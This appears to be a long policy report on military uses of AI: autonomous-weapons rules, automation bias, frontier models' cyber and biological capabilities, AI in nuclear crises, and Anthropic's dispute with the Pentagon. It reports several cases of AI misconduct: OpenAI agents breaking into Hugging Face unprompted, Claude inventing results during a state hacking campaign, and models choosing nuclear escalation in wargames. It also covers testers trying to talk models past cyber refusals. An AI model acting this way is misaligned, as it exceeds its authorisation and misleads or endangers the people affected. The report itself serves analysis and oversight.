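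The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department last substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires realistic testing, training for operators, and compliance with the laws of war and the department's ethical principles for AI. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, though people often assume that it does.

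Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, where a person may have only seconds to react. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Software that only recommends targets, including the kind that American forces reportedly used on thousands of targets in Iran, does not need this special review, the directive's strictest procedure, because a person still selects the targets. The laws of war and the department's other rules on targeting and AI still apply. The directive also sets no minimum time for a person to consider a recommendation, so an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds counts as the human decision-maker just as much as one who studies it for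 an hour. *Human control*, meaning a decision by someone with the time and information to judge, is a stricter standard.

### Do operators trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In the best-known military example, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and investigators found that crews had too little training to question it.

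*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested whether people rely too much on AI advice, in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could make soldiers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. However, the participants were members of the public and faced no physical danger.

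No comparable public experiment measures how often officers using Maven with a frontier model accept a wrong target. The armed forces could find out by planting known errors in exercises and recording how many staff catch at different speeds. But the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing weapons and assessing civilian harm, according to another report from the Brennan Center, so it is less able to do such studies. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that as AI tools become routine, the need for speed may displace human consideration.

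Software could show the age of every piece of intelligence and flag any target that nobody had checked recently, but staff in a hurry can skip such warnings, as they reportedly did before Minab. A rule against approving a strike until someone has resolved the warning would be harder to ignore, but would also reduce the number of targets a command could hit in a day.

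## Can frontier models serve as cyber or biological weapons?

Frontier models can already carry out much of a cyberattack by themselves, at least on networks that nobody is watching. There is less evidence on biological weapons. The one large laboratory trial found that the models gave beginners no clear benefit, but it used models from mid-2025 and did not test what a state's trained scientists could do with them.

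### Why a general model can be a weapon

A government can use a model as a cyber weapon even if nobody designed it for that purpose. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, notice where it does something its author did not intend, and confirm that the flaw is real. An attacker needs the same skills, and the main difference is that they then exploit the flaw instead of repairing it. Developers therefore cannot remove the dangerous ability without making the model worse at the programming that many customers pay for.

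Instead, they train models to refuse harmful requests and watch for suspicious accounts. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to talk its models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can keep trying, although each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. These safeguards do not restrict a government whose supplier agrees to lift them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the refusals out of it.

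Biology has the same overlap, since advice on growing cells for a vaccine can also help someone grow a pathogen. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, but a person has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence on cyber ability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on "cyber ranges", or simulated networks. In a range called The Last Ones, a complete attack on a small company takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

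A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed. Both versions had the same name, so a government that tests a model once cannot assume the result still holds a month later.

These networks were easy targets. AISI gave the models access at the start and did not penalise them for setting off alarms, and nobody was defending the networks. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy has the protections a careful company would use, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved it.

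| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
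| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Zero Energy still leaves out much of what protects a real organisation, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and the models' own safeguards were off too. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. But the network also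 lacked the careless users and forgotten old machines that often make a real attacker's job easier. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them.

The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. His reading is reasonable, because Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can get through a protected network autonomously, but it did not test whether they could do so without alerting a competent security team.

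### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also measures a cyber version of METR's time horizon, set at 80% success instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

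The measure has since become less useful because the models can now complete almost all the tasks. Only six tasks in the set take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It also limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results stay comparable over time, but this limit understates what newer models can do.

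On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. OpenAI still sold the model, but restricted its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

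The Critical label is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, though outside tests broadly support it. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed most of them.

### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case of a state apparently using a frontier model for cyberattacks. The company said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.

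Security researchers raised several doubts. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let others check the account or look for the same intruders on their own networks. The attackers mostly used common tools, which defenders already knew how to detect. Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. China denied involvement. Anthropic also benefits commercially when customers believe that its model is powerful and that the company catches misuse.

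Later events make the account more plausible but don't confirm who was responsible. AISI's tests show that newer models can do this sort of work, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. If Anthropic's description is right, GTG-1002 gained extra labour more than new knowledge. A state hacking group already knows how to break into a bank, but it has a limited number of skilled people, and a model lets each of them attack more targets.

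The NCSC has reported a similar pattern more widely, with a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. In November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI appeared to have enabled it. Investigators had not yet published findings to support this.

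ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the NCSC's annual report, which forecasts repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states.

### Repair a flaw or keep it?

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can either tell the maker, who can then repair it for everyone, or keep it secret for spying and attack. The choice is hard because the same software runs in its own hospitals and in its rival's ministries. In the United States, a group of agencies weighs these interests for each flaw. Since 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, often before users have a fix.

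When a government keeps a software flaw secret so that it can exploit it, others can end up exploiting it too. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a flaw in Windows for years before unknown hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in 2017. North Korean hackers then used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

Frontier models help governments find more software flaws, but they probably also shorten how long a government can keep them secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of such a collection each year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. If several countries' models searched the same code and the yearly rate rose to 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would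 fall to 3%. Any large rise would strengthen the case for repairing flaws, because a government that kept them secret would be leaving its own systems exposed for the sake of a weapon that might soon be useless.

In December 2026 the US government chose to warn people about encryption weaknesses that an intelligence agency could have exploited if nobody else knew of them. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption systems. On 2 December the NSA urged agencies that work with national security systems to move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

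The public evidence does not show how serious these discoveries are. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstates what the NSA said, and American agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement. Outsiders cannot know whether the government withheld other discoveries.

### Project Glasswing and the question of access

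Governments must also decide who may use a model that is good at finding flaws. Anthropic made this decision itself in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. Harris and Cho report that the company withheld the model because it could find and exploit software flaws. The partners included rival AI companies, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 through Glasswing, this time in collaboration with the US government.

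The idea was to let defenders search for flaws first. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that more than 99% of the flaws did not yet have a fix. Outsiders could not verify most of them without learning details that would help attackers, but the share without a fix suggests that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

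Allies, and even rivals, get some of the benefit without having access to the model. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, users in Warsaw and Beijing get the fix too, and it may close a hole that American spies were using. But a Polish power company also runs specialised software that no Glasswing partner has any reason to examine. To protect that software, the company needs the model or help from someone who has it.

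For the United States, wider sharing would make its allies' networks safer, including those that carry US military traffic, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse the model or leak access to it. Allies have reason to doubt that access would last, since Washington's export order of June 2026 cut them off from Mythos 5 without warning. They could instead wait for open-weight models, which the NCSC expects to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, but attackers will have those models too. Restricting a model therefore delays attackers by months, which helps only if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

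### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

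Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

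Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group), though chance could explain the difference. A larger share of the AI group also reached the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, in 21 of 22 cases. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

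The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and beginners could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to show than describe. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be serious obstacles for a real attacker. Its main weakness as a guide to current risk is its age, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

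Anthropic has drawn more worrying conclusions from its own tests. In May 2025 it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Opus 4 was also among the models in the trial that found a weak result. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the company's own assessments, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests.

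### Helping a novice and helping a state

"Uplift" is the extra ability a person or group gains from using AI. The trial measured uplift to novices, who lack basic skills and may not notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can use the models better because they ask sharper questions and catch mistakes. The trial may therefore understate how much AI helps experts.

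A state programme already has most of what a novice lacks. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons and already had basic laboratory skills such as cell culture. AI would be more useful to such a programme for solving hard research problems, or for doing the same work with fewer people in a building that inspectors are less likely to notice. No public study measures either effect.

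States also have strong reasons not to use the biological weapons they could make. A contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all such weapons, although the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping programmes. These reasons are less likely to deter a small group that wants mass death. Novice uplift therefore matters mainly for terrorism, while uplift to a state matters for secret programmes and for rivals' suspicions about them. Governments have much less reason to hold back from cyber attacks, which they routinely carry out against each other, usually without starting a war.

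### Does attack or defence gain more?

An attacker can use a single flaw the day a model finds it, but defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it. Gekker and colleagues list the obstacles as distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost, any of which can delay a fix that already exists. Some old industrial systems cannot take updates at all. A published fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw, so slow organisations have less time to install it as attackers get faster. The NCSC now advises patching within hours, not days, which many public bodies would struggle to do.

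Defenders have advantages too. They own the system, can read its code and settings, and can search it for as long as they like without hiding. When AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses, every model found something worth repairing. One weakness was a configuration error that an attacker could exploit only by combining five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A software maker can also run such a search before release and remove flaws for all its customers at once. Most attacks still depend on familiar failings. According to ITPro's account of the NCSC report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a real account.

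Over the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more against organisations that are slow to repair their systems, while large software companies with early access to the best models may become harder to attack than they are now. AISI has not yet published a test of models against an active defence team, which would be the most useful missing evidence. Until it does, a government whose hospitals and power grid use many old systems has more to gain from repairing them than from another model that can attack a rival's systems.

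## Does AI make crises between nuclear powers more dangerous?

AI probably makes crises between nuclear powers more dangerous, though nobody has yet seen one in which advanced AI played a large part. AI could leave leaders less time to decide, mislead them about who is stronger, make them fear for their nuclear forces, or tempt them to let machines decide. A government can misjudge its rival or fear a disarming strike even if neither side has given AI any role in its nuclear forces. Frontier models have often used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but those results depend so much on the rules and wording of each game that they are a poor guide to a real crisis.

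### Less time to decide

AI can shorten the fighting that comes before any nuclear launch. If it helps an attacker find and hit targets faster, a government may lose its radars and communications in hours instead of days, while its diplomats work no faster than before. AI does not change the flight time of the missiles themselves. One launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, as it would have in the 1960s.

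President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 hours in recorded meetings on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Several first favoured bombing the Soviet missile sites but later supported a blockade. Leaders who expect an attack within hours might not have time to change their minds in this way. They also have less time to check an AI system's recommendation before accepting it.

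Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their adversaries. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. AI can also give leaders more time to think, by doing in seconds an analysis that used to take a staff officer an hour, but they lose that time if their rival uses its own AI to attack an hour sooner.

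### Misjudging who is stronger

Two governments that agree on their chances of winning a war can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both put their chances at 50%, each expects to gain 40 from war, so an even split is better for both. If each believes that its AI gives it a 65% chance of winning, each expects to gain 55 from war, and no division of the territory can give both of them that much.

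AI makes such confidence on both sides more likely because AI is hard to count. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its forces. It would be relying on radars or missiles that might not work. The rival could not easily warn the victim off, because revealing the hack would let the victim repair the damage.

### Fear for nuclear forces

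James Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power, but a state can act on a mistaken fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

Suppose state B hears that state A has an AI model able to track B's mobile missile launchers. In peacetime B could spend years building decoys, but in a crisis it has only days, so it sends the launchers out of their bases, puts them on alert and lets local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. A sees the launchers leave on satellite images but cannot tell whether B is taking a precaution or preparing to attack, which gives A a reason to strike before the launchers disperse. If B also fears that AI-assisted hackers will cut its command links, it could mistake an ordinary communications fault for the start of a war.

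These fears will be worst in states with few nuclear weapons or no missile submarines, since they have the most to lose from a partly successful strike.

### Letting machines warn or launch

A nuclear power could use AI to interpret its warning sensors, to advise its leaders, or to order a launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These pledges still allow AI to shape the warnings and options that people rely on when they decide. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, said that AI would support decisions in nuclear command but must never make them.

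The closest precedent for an automated launch is the Soviet "dead hand" system, built in the 1980s. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and its links to the leadership had failed, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Such a system can reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on an uncertain warning, because they are sure their side could still retaliate after an attack. But a sensor fault during a communications failure could start a nuclear war.

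Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggests another motive: automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because it leaves people with less control. But AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary may be able to manipulate it.

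### What Petrov did in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Tension was high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites' sensors as the flames of missiles.

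Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a report of an attack. But he asked whether the warning made sense, using knowledge the warning system did not have. A simple program that passed on every alert the satellites rated as reliable would have reported an attack.

A frontier model would be less rigid. Given the same facts, it might well reach Petrov's conclusion, partly because its training text describes the case. Better image analysis might have recognised the sunlight and prevented the alarm. A false alarm unlike any on record would be a harder test, and engineers have no real nuclear attacks on which to train or check a model. If the model were wrong, it could be wrong in the same way at every warning post that used it. People vary more, but that is not always an advantage. Petrov thought that a different duty officer might have reported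 an attack that night.

### Models in simulated crises

Researchers study how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis by running simulations with language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early experiment. In each simulation, one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 days, choosing daily from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, most of them even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

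Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a player's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and notified only that player.

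In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the rival's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the program's accidents escalated lesser nuclear attacks or threats. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

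GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Even so, a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

### How much depends on the rules

Payne's scoring encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. The game then ended, so the loser could not retaliate. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The rules do not fully explain the escalation, though, because GPT-5.2 once played a copy of itself for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon.

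In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made launching even more attractive by having a model advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always won. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the 40% to 93%. This seemingly unimportant change to the prompt had a larger effect than many real changes in a crisis might.

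Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Payne's game. Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran the largest later test, in which eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in under 2%. The combined rate for threats and use also depended on which country the model was advising, from about 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. Some of that difference may reflect real nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

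GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Reward for force | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a whole crisis | Territory, and victory if far enough ahead | 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Advise on the final move against a rival without nuclear weapons | Certain victory | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
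| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | None | Under 2% of answers |

A whole game gives a model many more chances to use nuclear weapons than one question does. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so in roughly 28% of 16-turn games, which is about the average length of Payne's games. Repetition accounts for part of the gap between Payne's figure and Jensen's, and the scoring and deadlines probably account for much of the rest. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that games between AIs are too complex for simple causes of escalation to be isolated, so it varies a few details of one short scenario instead.

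Prompt wording can also make models more peaceful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Adding a request of fewer than 50 words to consider de-escalation cut the model's average escalation score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security work are premature. But they ran each version only ten times, and the score did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that conceded everything would have scored well. Careless wording can presumably also make a model more aggressive.

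### Models beside human experts

None of these experiments had people play the same game, so they cannot show that models are more warlike than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both groups played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

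GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically, but all three models were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive.

The models were worst at imitating disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues describe the simulated discussions as having a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether they told a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a game to predict a rival cabinet's decisions would miss the disagreements that often determine them. However, these models are old, and newer ones may imitate people better.

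### From player to adviser

Armed forces are much more likely to use a model as an adviser than to put it in command, and a model's moves in a game do not show how people would respond to its advice. A president might ignore a recommendation to threaten nuclear use, or the recommendation might make the threat seem like a normal option, as Jensen and colleagues fear.

Inconsistent advice could do harm even if it were sensible on average. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore bring opposite recommendations from the same model to the same meeting, and an officer who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it.

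Testing whether AI makes nuclear crises more dangerous requires human participants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and members of the public use advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appears to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, though the experiment could not prove this. Participants had to identify military targets, which is much simpler than deciding whether a rival is bluffing about nuclear war.

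### Could AI steady a crisis?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in RAND's volume on the AGI race that developing AGI faster could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues, who cite her and others, summarise the case. Advanced AI could give leaders better information and help monitor arms control agreements. It might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental limits that cause misjudgements, and it might let states make commitments they could not later break. AI could also help a state protect its nuclear forces, which would reduce the fear of a first strike.

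Better information is reassuring only if a state cannot also use it to attack. A system that watches a rival's launchers closely enough to confirm that they are not preparing to fire also reveals where they are. Inspectors who share their findings with both sides would partly avoid this problem, but a national intelligence service has no reason to share them.

The argument about emotion is also weaker than it first appears. Anger and pride can make leaders reckless, but Payne notes that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A model that reasons calmly about nuclear war may lack that restraint. Payne argued in an earlier article, cited by Rendall and colleagues, that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

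The most promising use of AI is to check warnings for error, as better image analysis might have done in 1983, but a model that screens out false alarms may also mislabel a real attack as one. A state whose submarines would survive that attack could tolerate the mistake, because it could still retaliate hours later. A state that expects to lose its weapons in the first strike would not have that option, so it has the strongest reason to launch on a warning that nobody has had time to check.

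## Can an AI company set limits on military use?

An AI company can refuse to sell its models to the armed forces, or offer to sell them with conditions. In the United States, insisting on conditions became riskier in 2026. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, the Defense Department banned its models from the department's own systems and from its contractors' defence work. One federal court struck down part of the government's response, and another upheld the ban.

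### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the defence department looser terms than it gave the public. The department's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Despite these limits, the department granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

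In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI website. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, so the supplier cannot add limits. It would permit the model's use in many autonomous weapons, because American policy regulates but does not ban them. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should decide how the model is used, not about a planned operation.

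Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from December to early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier's products on national-security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

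### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude to write its advertisements. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

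On 4 March Anthropic received notice that Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and covers the military's most sensitive information systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a broader procurement law of 2018. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains the procedure. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's order on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported in April that the judges gave more weight to the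 military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

### Why the courts disagreed

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
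| Main reason for the ban | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Required before the ban | Sufficient afterwards |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, two to one |

The difference comes largely from the wording of the laws. Lin ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract was not an adversary trying to subvert a military system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit as saying it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the law she applied. But Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that under the 2018 law a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation.

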